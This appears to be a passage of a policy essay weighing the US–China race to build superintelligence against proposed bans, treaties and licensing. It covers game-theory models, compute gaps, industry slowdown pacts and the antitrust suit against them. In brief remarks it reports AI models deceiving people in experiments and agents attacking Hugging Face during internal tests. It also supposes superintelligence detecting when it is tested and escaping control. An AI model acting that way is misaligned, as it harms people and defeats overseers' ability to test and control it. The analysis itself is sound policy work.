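Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% if we build first (r) and 2% if we and the rival both hold off (s). If the risk is 20% when the rival builds, building first reduces the risk only if there is more than a 44% chance that the rival will go ahead. If the rival's risk is 12%, the chance has to be above 80%. If the rival is just as careful as we are, building first never reduces the risk.

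The formula assumes that the winner's superintelligence keeps the rival from building one. If the rival builds its own a year later, the world runs both risks, 10% and then 20%, which together come to 28%. To avoid that, the winner would have to impose a ban on every other country, and people who think an agreed ban is unrealistic would be relying on it to do so.

A misaligned superintelligence would be equally deadly whichever country built it, so the fear of China makes the most sense for people who expect alignment to succeed. They can reasonably worry that a dictatorship with an obedient superintelligence would never lose power. The formula leaves out this danger. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is almost as bad as extinction would accept some extra risk of extinction to prevent it. But Chinese leaders have the same reason to fear an American superintelligence.

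In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But Bauschard sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that the country in the lead will control it. Amodei could answer that a country with a lead has time to be careful. That is a reason to want a lead only if the country uses it to slow down.

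### When is it in a country's interest to race?

Critics of a moratorium tend to treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Whether this describes superintelligence depends on how dangerous it would be for the side that builds it first.

In a simple model, two evenly matched countries each decide whether to race to build superintelligence. Each values controlling an aligned superintelligence at 100, the world as it is now at 60, life under a rival with superintelligence at 20, and death at 0. A country that races alone always wins. If both race, each has an even chance. Whoever wins, the superintelligence may kill everyone. The table shows the value one country can expect on average.

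| | 10% risk, rival pauses | 10% risk, rival races | 50% risk, rival pauses | 50% risk, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 60 | 18 | 60 | 10 |
| Race | 90 | 54 | 50 | 30 |

At a 10% risk, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 54, though both would get 60 if they paused. At a 50% risk, a country that races alone can expect only 50, so neither gains by breaking a joint pause. But if one country races, the other still does better by racing too, because pausing alone wouldn't remove the danger.

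At the higher risk, mistrust is the obstacle to pausing. A country should pause if it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that the other will too. If the risk were 80%, a chance of more than one in six would be enough.

The change comes at a risk of 40%, where the chance of victory is worth as much as the present world. If the present world were worth 90, the change would come at 10%. Countries that are content with what they have therefore stop at a lower risk.

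Roussel and colleagues work out a fuller version of this game. The players are a frontrunner and a laggard. Each either races, which gives its superintelligence a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, or pauses to make it completely safe, which makes it more likely to lose. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both players C. If its rival also pauses, a country does best to pause when

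C ≥ W/(1 − 0.85) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1.

Here L is the country's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice, and B measures how much racing improves its odds. B is larger when countries are more confident about what it takes to build superintelligence. The next table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) in which the countries are fairly confident (B = 1.5).

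| How costly a catastrophe must be before a country pauses | Equal rivals | Frontrunner with a 73% chance of winning | Laggard with a 27% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other side also pauses | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Even if the other side races | 8.9 | 4.3 | 13.4 |

A figure of 1.6 means that the drop from a safe defeat to catastrophe is 1.6 times the drop from victory to a safe defeat. Most citizens would probably consider extinction at least that much worse than defeat, but a ruler who expects to be killed after losing might not.

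When the cost is low, both countries race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. For equal rivals, a cost between 1.6 and 8.9 leads to Trust, where a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. Above 8.9 is Safe Harmony, where each country would pause even if the other raced. If one country is far ahead, the result can also be Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

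A lead therefore makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. Sharing the benefits makes both more willing. If W falls to 0.7, the threshold for equal rivals drops from 1.6 to 0.8.

The model assumes that a pause removes all the risk, which favours a moratorium. But the contest continues under its "pause", and one side still wins a safe superintelligence, so the model is closer to describing two careful competitors than a ban. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding more countries would leave less room for agreement.

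In practice, the answer depends on how dangerous leaders believe superintelligence to be. The paper cites President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as evidence that governments increasingly see the danger, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a game-theory study for the research organisation RAND, similarly finds that shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. But a government that doesn't believe in those risks will continue to treat the decision as a prisoner's dilemma.

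### How close is China?

Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives some idea of the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion and has the computing capacity of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The world's largest AI data centre already had about that much in August 2024, according to a separate Epoch AI analysis. By June 2025 the record was equivalent to 300,000 H100s, and has been doubling every seven months. Epoch projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 by early 2028, so it will fall further behind if the record keeps growing at that pace.

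China as a whole is also far behind in making chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory will grow from almost threefold to ninefold. These figures imply that Nvidia's chips will still provide about a hundred times as much computing power as Huawei's in 2028.

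American chip exports could narrow the gap much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Allowing such sales would weaken the US government's case that it shouldn't slow down because it is in a race with China.

The gap between the models themselves is smaller. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, as capable. One likely reason is that followers can learn from what the leaders have already shown to work. If so, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because it would have less to copy.

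Chinese companies want superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards it, with more than $53 billion of investment. But in January, Chinese technology leaders played down their chances of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

Chinese officials talk more about governance than about winning. Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI, and the head of the Ministry of State Security wants a system for managing AI's security risks. Neither statement commits China to stopping short of superintelligence. But after Xi's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

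Amodei's September essay called for cooperation with China, but also for the United States to keep withholding advanced chips from it. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry also criticised the essay. Roussel and colleagues' model supports part of each side's case, because withholding chips preserves the lead that would let the United States pause but also gives China more reason to refuse to do so.

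The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the race argument. China probably couldn't use a short American slowdown to take a commanding lead, but if the United States stopped for decades and China didn't, China could well build superintelligence first.

### Should a government keep its options open?

In September 2026 RAND recommended a strategy called "Freedom of Action" to the US government. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises it in a newsletter. Because nobody knows how the transition to superintelligence will go, RAND advises the United States to invest in being able to change course, for instance by developing AI safety, crisis plans and technology for verifying agreements. It compares seven strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China, a global moratorium and simply going faster. The best choice depends on five things that nobody yet knows:

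| Uncertainty | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Is dangerous AI close? | If so, strategies that buy time |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist? | If so, building it |
| Can countries agree to hold back? | If so, cooperation |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead and keep it? | If so, possibly acting alone |
| Can countries suppress rivals' programmes? | If so, deterring them by force |

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND study, also puts avoiding disaster and preserving long-term options ahead of winning the race.

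The investments make sense under almost any view of the risk, but not every option will stay open while the government prepares. A country that has paused can start again, whereas a moratorium is no longer possible once a company has launched a superintelligence. So the aim of keeping options open is a reason to slow down if danger may be close. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the United States is mostly accelerating, like a driver who spends everything on the engine and nothing on the brakes.

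### Does a careful builder in the lead make everyone safer?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, so a careful company can lower the risk from both its own models and those of other companies. Other companies can adopt its safety methods, and they have to match its practices to compete for staff. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

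He admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Suppose Anthropic's example reduces the risk by a tenth, but competition from Anthropic brings superintelligence forward by a year. If safety research in that year would also have reduced the risk by a tenth, the world is no safer.

The industry's history is discouraging, because people worried about existing AI companies have repeatedly started competitors in the hope of doing better. OpenAI's founders worried in 2015 about Google controlling AGI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreeing with the company about safety, and Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, presented xAI as a safer alternative in 2023.

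It is also hard for outsiders to know which companies are careful. O'Sullivan dismisses Anthropic's approach as "safety theatre". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and wrote on resigning that "neither company is acting responsibly". Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, which is some evidence of good intentions. But if nobody knows how to align superintelligence, even the most careful company can't do it, and the safest use of its lead is to stop.

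### Can the companies slow down together?

In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead (Quartz, 2026). A credible slowdown would need several leading companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. In July, Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the employees' letter about slowing automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). Altman said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

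Amodei published his plan on 12 September. It would put independent evaluators inside each company, have companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and then seek coordination with China. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Competitors in the United States can't simply agree to slow down, because the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for a waiver.

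Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, arguing that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and don't allege that the safety concerns are fake (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk they were taking. They seek triple damages and an order to stop.

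A sincere concern for safety may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that such competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the court held that only Congress could exempt an industry on such grounds. Companies face less legal risk if each slows down independently, or if they ask Congress for a law that slows them all.

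The subscribers don't object to companies seeking regulation or an exemption, but their lawyer says private agreements between powerful companies are the wrong way to control AI. That is a fair concern, because a pact could also protect the leading companies from new competitors. But it is a reason for the government to set the limits rather than for the companies to keep racing. Among American companies, "someone else will build it" is true only as long as American law allows them to build it.

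### Does "they would do it anyway" excuse doing it?

Even if a rival will build superintelligence, a company can't justify building it just by pointing this out. A hired killer is still guilty if the client had a second killer ready and the victim would have died either way.

RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* applies a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Nagel to AI strategy. Some reasons are the same for everyone, such as the reason to reduce suffering. Others depend on who is acting, such as a duty that comes with a role or a promise. Nagel thinks both kinds are genuine and that reasoning can't remove the tension between them. If joining the race would lower the total risk, everyone has a reason to want it. But each builder also has a duty not to endanger people, even when someone else is about to break theirs.

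The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a similar example in 1973. A laboratory offers George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, a job working on them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and work faster. Williams thought George could still be right to refuse, because people are responsible for their own actions in a way they aren't for other people's.

This can't be the whole answer when the stakes are high enough. Firefighters sometimes burn a strip of forest to stop a wildfire, and they are right to do so if the wildfire is close, their own fire will stop it and do less damage, and there is no safer way. It would be a crime to burn down a forest just because a fire might come one day.

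By the same standard, a country could be justified in building superintelligence if a more reckless rival was about to build it, building first would stop the rival, and the country had seriously tried to reach an agreement. These conditions aren't met at the end of 2026, though they could be later. China is well behind in computing power, no company has shown it could control a superintelligence, and negotiations have barely begun.

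A government or company that joins a race because others will build the technology anyway should leave when that reason no longer applies. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the Manhattan Project. By the end of 1944, it was clear that Germany was not close to completing a bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

In November 2026 Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". On 6 December he said that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Anyone who would build superintelligence only because a rival might otherwise build it first has a strong reason to seek an agreement that stops both, since it would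 remove their reason for building it.

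## Would a prohibition do more harm than good?

An agreement between the United States and China could remove the fear that someone else will build superintelligence first, but it might do more harm than it prevents. It could hold back useful AI for decades, or collapse when that would be most dangerous. How likely either outcome is depends on what the agreement forbids and how governments enforce it.

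### What has been proposed?

The most detailed plan is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and, if necessary, use sanctions to make others join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months. A deal between the two that did not bind other countries might gain a couple of years.

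The treaty would ban anyone from using more than 10²⁴ calculations to train a model. Developers would need approval and monitoring above 10²², and would face no restrictions below that. People could keep using existing models, but the limit for new ones is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many calculations to train as the treaty would allow.

Enforcement depends on finding the specialised chips that the largest models need. Intelligence agencies and police would look for them using supply records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and inspectors would check how owners used their chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored site. Together, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take two years to reach the treaty's upper limit.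 A hundred such clusters would take a week, if their owners could make them work together efficiently.

Better training methods would weaken the limit by reducing the number of calculations needed to train an equally capable model. If that number fell by two thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train now would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The treaty would therefore also restrict research, and inspectors would interview researchers. Ideas are much harder to police than chips because researchers can work on them with pencil and paper.

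A June 2026 essay in the magazine Persuasion argues that countries could monitor a ban because advanced AI, like nuclear weapons, requires a large industrial process. One reader replied that the right learning algorithm might need no more computing power than today's data centres have, so outsiders could not tell what the researchers were making. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists. If it does, efforts to monitor chips will eventually fail, but for now the leading companies rely on enormous data centres.

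In the United States, Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

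In Britain, the House of Lords debated an international moratorium in January (Hansard, 2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September. ControlAI drafted the bill, and Sobel is one of more than 125 parliamentarians who support the organisation's call for binding rules. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government opposed Sobel's bill but was considering narrower measures against threats to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The bill's next debate was due on 13 November, according to Stan.

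The table compares the draft treaty, the American bill and ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill.

| | Draft treaty | American bill | British draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prohibition | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Building or deploying superintelligence | Building, deploying or operating superintelligence, and automating AI research |
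| Rules for lesser AI | Approval and monitoring above 10²² operations | A pause above 10²⁵ operations until a new department has set rules | Compulsory precautions against improving dangerous skills |
| Heaviest penalty | Sanctions on countries, and disruption of the project if needed | 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies | Life in prison, and for companies a fine of £18 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is greater |
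| When the ban ends | When development can proceed safely | Never, unless Congress repeals it | Never, unless Parliament repeals it |

All three would stop more than superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, which would give up the benefits of more capable AI short of superintelligence. They also admit their treaty would hurt industry and financial markets, end America's technological lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors.

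### Can a law define superintelligence?

A common objection to a ban is that nobody can say exactly what it would forbid. Sanders and Casar's official summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. This definition would also cover AGI. The summary does not specify whether "human" means an average person or the best expert. If it means an average person, the ban might already cover models that companies were selling in 2026.

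The bill as introduced is somewhat narrower. According to Stan, it would ban systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. But it would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the ability to deceive people. Some existing models have deceived people in experiments, so a court that read this literally could outlaw an ordinary chatbot.

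The British draft defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. This describes the danger more directly than a comparison with human intelligence would, and it would cover a system that could overpower an army but was worse than humans at other tasks. However, a developer may not find out that a system can do this until it does it. The definition isn't settled either. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes another proposal from 2026, which defined superintelligence partly by its ability to "upend international stability".

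Lawmakers can avoid much of this difficulty by forbidding something easier to measure. It is hard to define when a driver is too drunk, so most countries set a limit on alcohol in the blood. Some drivers are dangerous below the limit and others could drive safely above it, but everyone can know what the law requires. A limit on the number of calculations used to train an AI system works the same way.

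The British draft would also forbid steps towards superintelligence. Developers would have to take precautions against improving an AI's ability to hack computers, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology by itself. Letting AI do a substantial part of AI research with little human direction would be a separate crime.

These substitutes can prohibit the wrong things. ESM3, a model that helps biologists design proteins, took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would have forbidden it unless negotiators had exempted such models. The British draft would probably make it a crime to repeat Anthropic's experiment in which AI agents found ways to reduce deception in other models, since those agents chose their own training methods and the draft does not accept good intentions as a defence. Lawmakers could exempt safety research, but companies would then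 have a reason to describe their other work as safety research.

Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, criticised the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025 as too vague to turn into policy. The treaty and the bills, whatever their other faults, partly answer this criticism because they are detailed. The Statement's condition that scientists agree superintelligence can be built safely is harder to make sense of, because they can't test a system that doesn't exist. If a government let one laboratory build it for testing, that laboratory would run the risk the ban is meant to prevent, and would have no competitors if it succeeded.

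Scientists would instead have to reach agreement from theory and from experiments on weaker systems. Engineers approve new bridges this way before anyone drives across them, but they have a well-tested theory of how bridges behave. No comparable theory exists for AI, so the condition is demanding, though not meaningless.

### Would licensing do the job with less harm?

Townhall's *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) argues for regulation and better security instead of a ban. Some people who worry about superintelligence also have doubts about a ban. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

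Congress has three major proposals of this kind, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
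- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

Licensing can work much like a conditional ban. A regulator that refused every application to build superintelligence until someone proved it safe would be enforcing such a ban. In practice, the two differ in when the regulator steps in and what happens when nobody knows whether a system is safe.

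Approval before release may come too late, because AI agents can do harm during internal tests, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face. Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act might have noticed the problem earlier. The Sanders–Casar bill goes further for advanced AI below superintelligence. It would require companies to submit plans before development and get approval again before public deployment.

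Better security is worth having under any policy, because it makes it harder for criminals to steal a powerful model and for a rogue AI to break into a hospital's computers. But it wouldn't stop a company from building a superintelligence that nobody could control, and such a system might find weaknesses that people had missed.

Licensing is the better choice if regulators can tell a safe system from a dangerous one, because it allows the safe one. Regulators may be able to do this for many of today's models, whose failures are mostly survivable. They have no reliable way to do it for superintelligence, which might recognise when it was being tested, so a licence would be based on a guess. A government could therefore license ordinary AI and prohibit superintelligence, as the American bill proposes.

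### How could a ban backfire?

Bostrom accepts that a pause can be the right choice, as it is in several of his models, but he warns that a badly implemented one "could do more harm than good". Several of the dangers he has in mind arise even if the law is well drafted.

A prohibition could move the work to less careful people. In 2001, while the US government was deciding whether to restrict research on embryonic stem cells, Roger Pedersen, a leading researcher in the field, left San Francisco for Cambridge. AI researchers could move just as easily, and a country that welcomed them might demand fewer precautions. A government might also forbid companies to build superintelligence but have its armed forces continue the work in secret.

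However, a new host country for AI researchers would also need an enormous number of advanced chips, which the leading countries could refuse to sell. The British draft applies to the government as well as to companies, so it would outlaw a secret military project in Britain. These are good protections against a small country that wants to attract a few researchers, but they would do much less against a large country that already has its own chips and researchers. That is why Scher and colleagues want China in the agreement from the start.

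Enforcement could also become oppressive. Under the British draft, inspectors could enter business premises, operate a company's AI systems and forbid the company to record what the inspectors did. If a minister thought an AI's dangerous skills were becoming a threat to national security, the government could order the AI's developer to stop for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no law. The government could renew the order after explaining its reasons to Parliament. An authoritarian government could use such powers to punish a critic or favour a friendly company.

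At first, most of this burden would fall on companies with large data centres, and inspectors could not enter private homes. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty carries some risk of authoritarian abuse but think the present race carries more, since advanced AI could give governments much better tools for surveillance. That comparison is reasonable for a short ban but weakens over time. If the price of computing power halves every two and a half years, the $500,000 cluster that the treaty allows without monitoring will cost about $31,000 after ten years. Governments would then have to monitor small businesses and hobbyists, or accept that some of them could train forbidden models.

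A pause could also end with a sudden leap. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year. If training paused for five years while factories kept making chips, the first developer afterwards could use about a thousand times as much computing power as the last one before the pause. Society would then face several years' worth of changes in a few months, with less chance to learn from the failures of weaker systems.

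Nobody has paused AI for long enough to show how large this effect would be. Governments could reduce it by limiting chip production as well as use, and by raising the training limit in steps, with time to study each new generation of models. The treaty's restrictions on research would also leave fewer untried ideas when the ban ended. But these measures make the ban more expensive, and gradual steps require countries to keep cooperating just when each has the most to gain from moving first.

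Bostrom also worries that if politicians ban AI that turns out to be harmless, people may ignore the next warning, even if it is correct. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a form of swine flu that it feared would cause a pandemic. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after reports that some recipients had developed a rare paralysing illness. Critics have cited the programme as an example of overreaction ever since.

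Caution doesn't always damage trust, though. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. The next year, scientists at a conference in California agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, and regulators relaxed those rules as evidence grew that the work was safe. Few people now think the biologists discredited themselves. It helped that they explained from the beginning what they didn't know, and that they could learn more from small experiments in secure laboratories. AI researchers could be equally open about what they don't know, but they might find it harder to learn from small experiments, because some dangers may appear only in very capable systems.

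Finally, a pause might never end. Officials get blamed for disasters they allowed, but seldom for cures that their bans prevented. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of the noise. The rule limited speed instead of noise, so it forbade even quieter supersonic designs for more than fifty years.

The American bill has a similar weakness. Stan reports that its pause on advanced AI would end only when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so a president or Congress could prolong the pause by not filling the posts. The simplest remedy is to give the pause an end date and require a vote to renew it, but a divided legislature might then let a necessary ban expire. Whether that would be worse than an overlong pause depends on how much of humanity's future requires superintelligence.

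### What does past restraint show?

Cappelletti quotes Sanders comparing a ban to the nuclear agreements between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles and let each country inspect the other's bases. The treaty shows that bitter rivals can accept intrusive checks when both fear the same disaster. But a missile is much easier to count than a training run, and each side kept thousands of other nuclear weapons in case the other cheated. The treaty also ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

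Human cloning is the most encouraging example, because restraint has held so far. Many countries banned it after scientists cloned a sheep, and Britain introduced prison sentences of up to ten years. The offence, placing a cloned embryo in a woman's womb, was easy to define. Scientists kept to the ban even as the technology improved, and in 2018 Chinese researchers announced the first monkeys cloned by the method used for the sheep.

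However, cloning was an easy technology to give up. It had no military use, it was dangerous for the child, and most people found it repugnant. Restraint also failed in the closely related field of gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies with edited genes, despite a broad consensus against it, and later went to prison. The rule was still useful after that violation because only a few children were affected, whereas a single successful violation of a ban on superintelligence might make the ban useless.

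The treaty that bans biological weapons shows the danger of a ban without inspections. The Soviet Union helped to write it in the early 1970s, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a weapons programme that violated it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because its generals had little use for them, but few generals would think superintelligence had so little use.

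Inspectors would, however, have an easier job with AI than with biological weapons, at least until training needs much less computing power. A data centre large enough to train a leading model uses as much electricity as a city, while a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. The world survived the Soviet programme because nobody used most of what it produced, but a secret superintelligence could escape without anyone deciding to use it.

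Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons offer the closest model for enforcing a prohibition, because the International Atomic Energy Agency has decades of experience inspecting nuclear sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq pursued a bomb in secret while inspectors visited only the places it had declared. The agency responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites in countries that sign it. Scher and colleagues apply this lesson by including similar inspections in their plan.

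But the nuclear treaty barred most countries from acquiring weapons they didn't have, while letting five countries keep theirs. Under a ban on superintelligence, the two countries closest to building it would have to give up the most. The ban would also have to be stricter, because humanity has survived North Korea's bomb but might not survive one country's superintelligence. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, sees this danger as a reason for hope, because no government benefits from a technology that nobody can control. That is true, but governments will act on it only if they believe superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

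Past bans have failed often enough that nobody should expect a perfect one. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone evades a ban and builds superintelligence. The ban then has an 82% chance of lasting ten years but only a 36% chance of lasting fifty. Cheaper chips and better training methods would probably make evasion easier each year, so the chance of a ban lasting decades could be lower than this. A government that relied on a ban would have to use the early years, when enforcement is easiest, to find out how to make superintelligence safe or how to detect attempts to build it that don't need large data centres.
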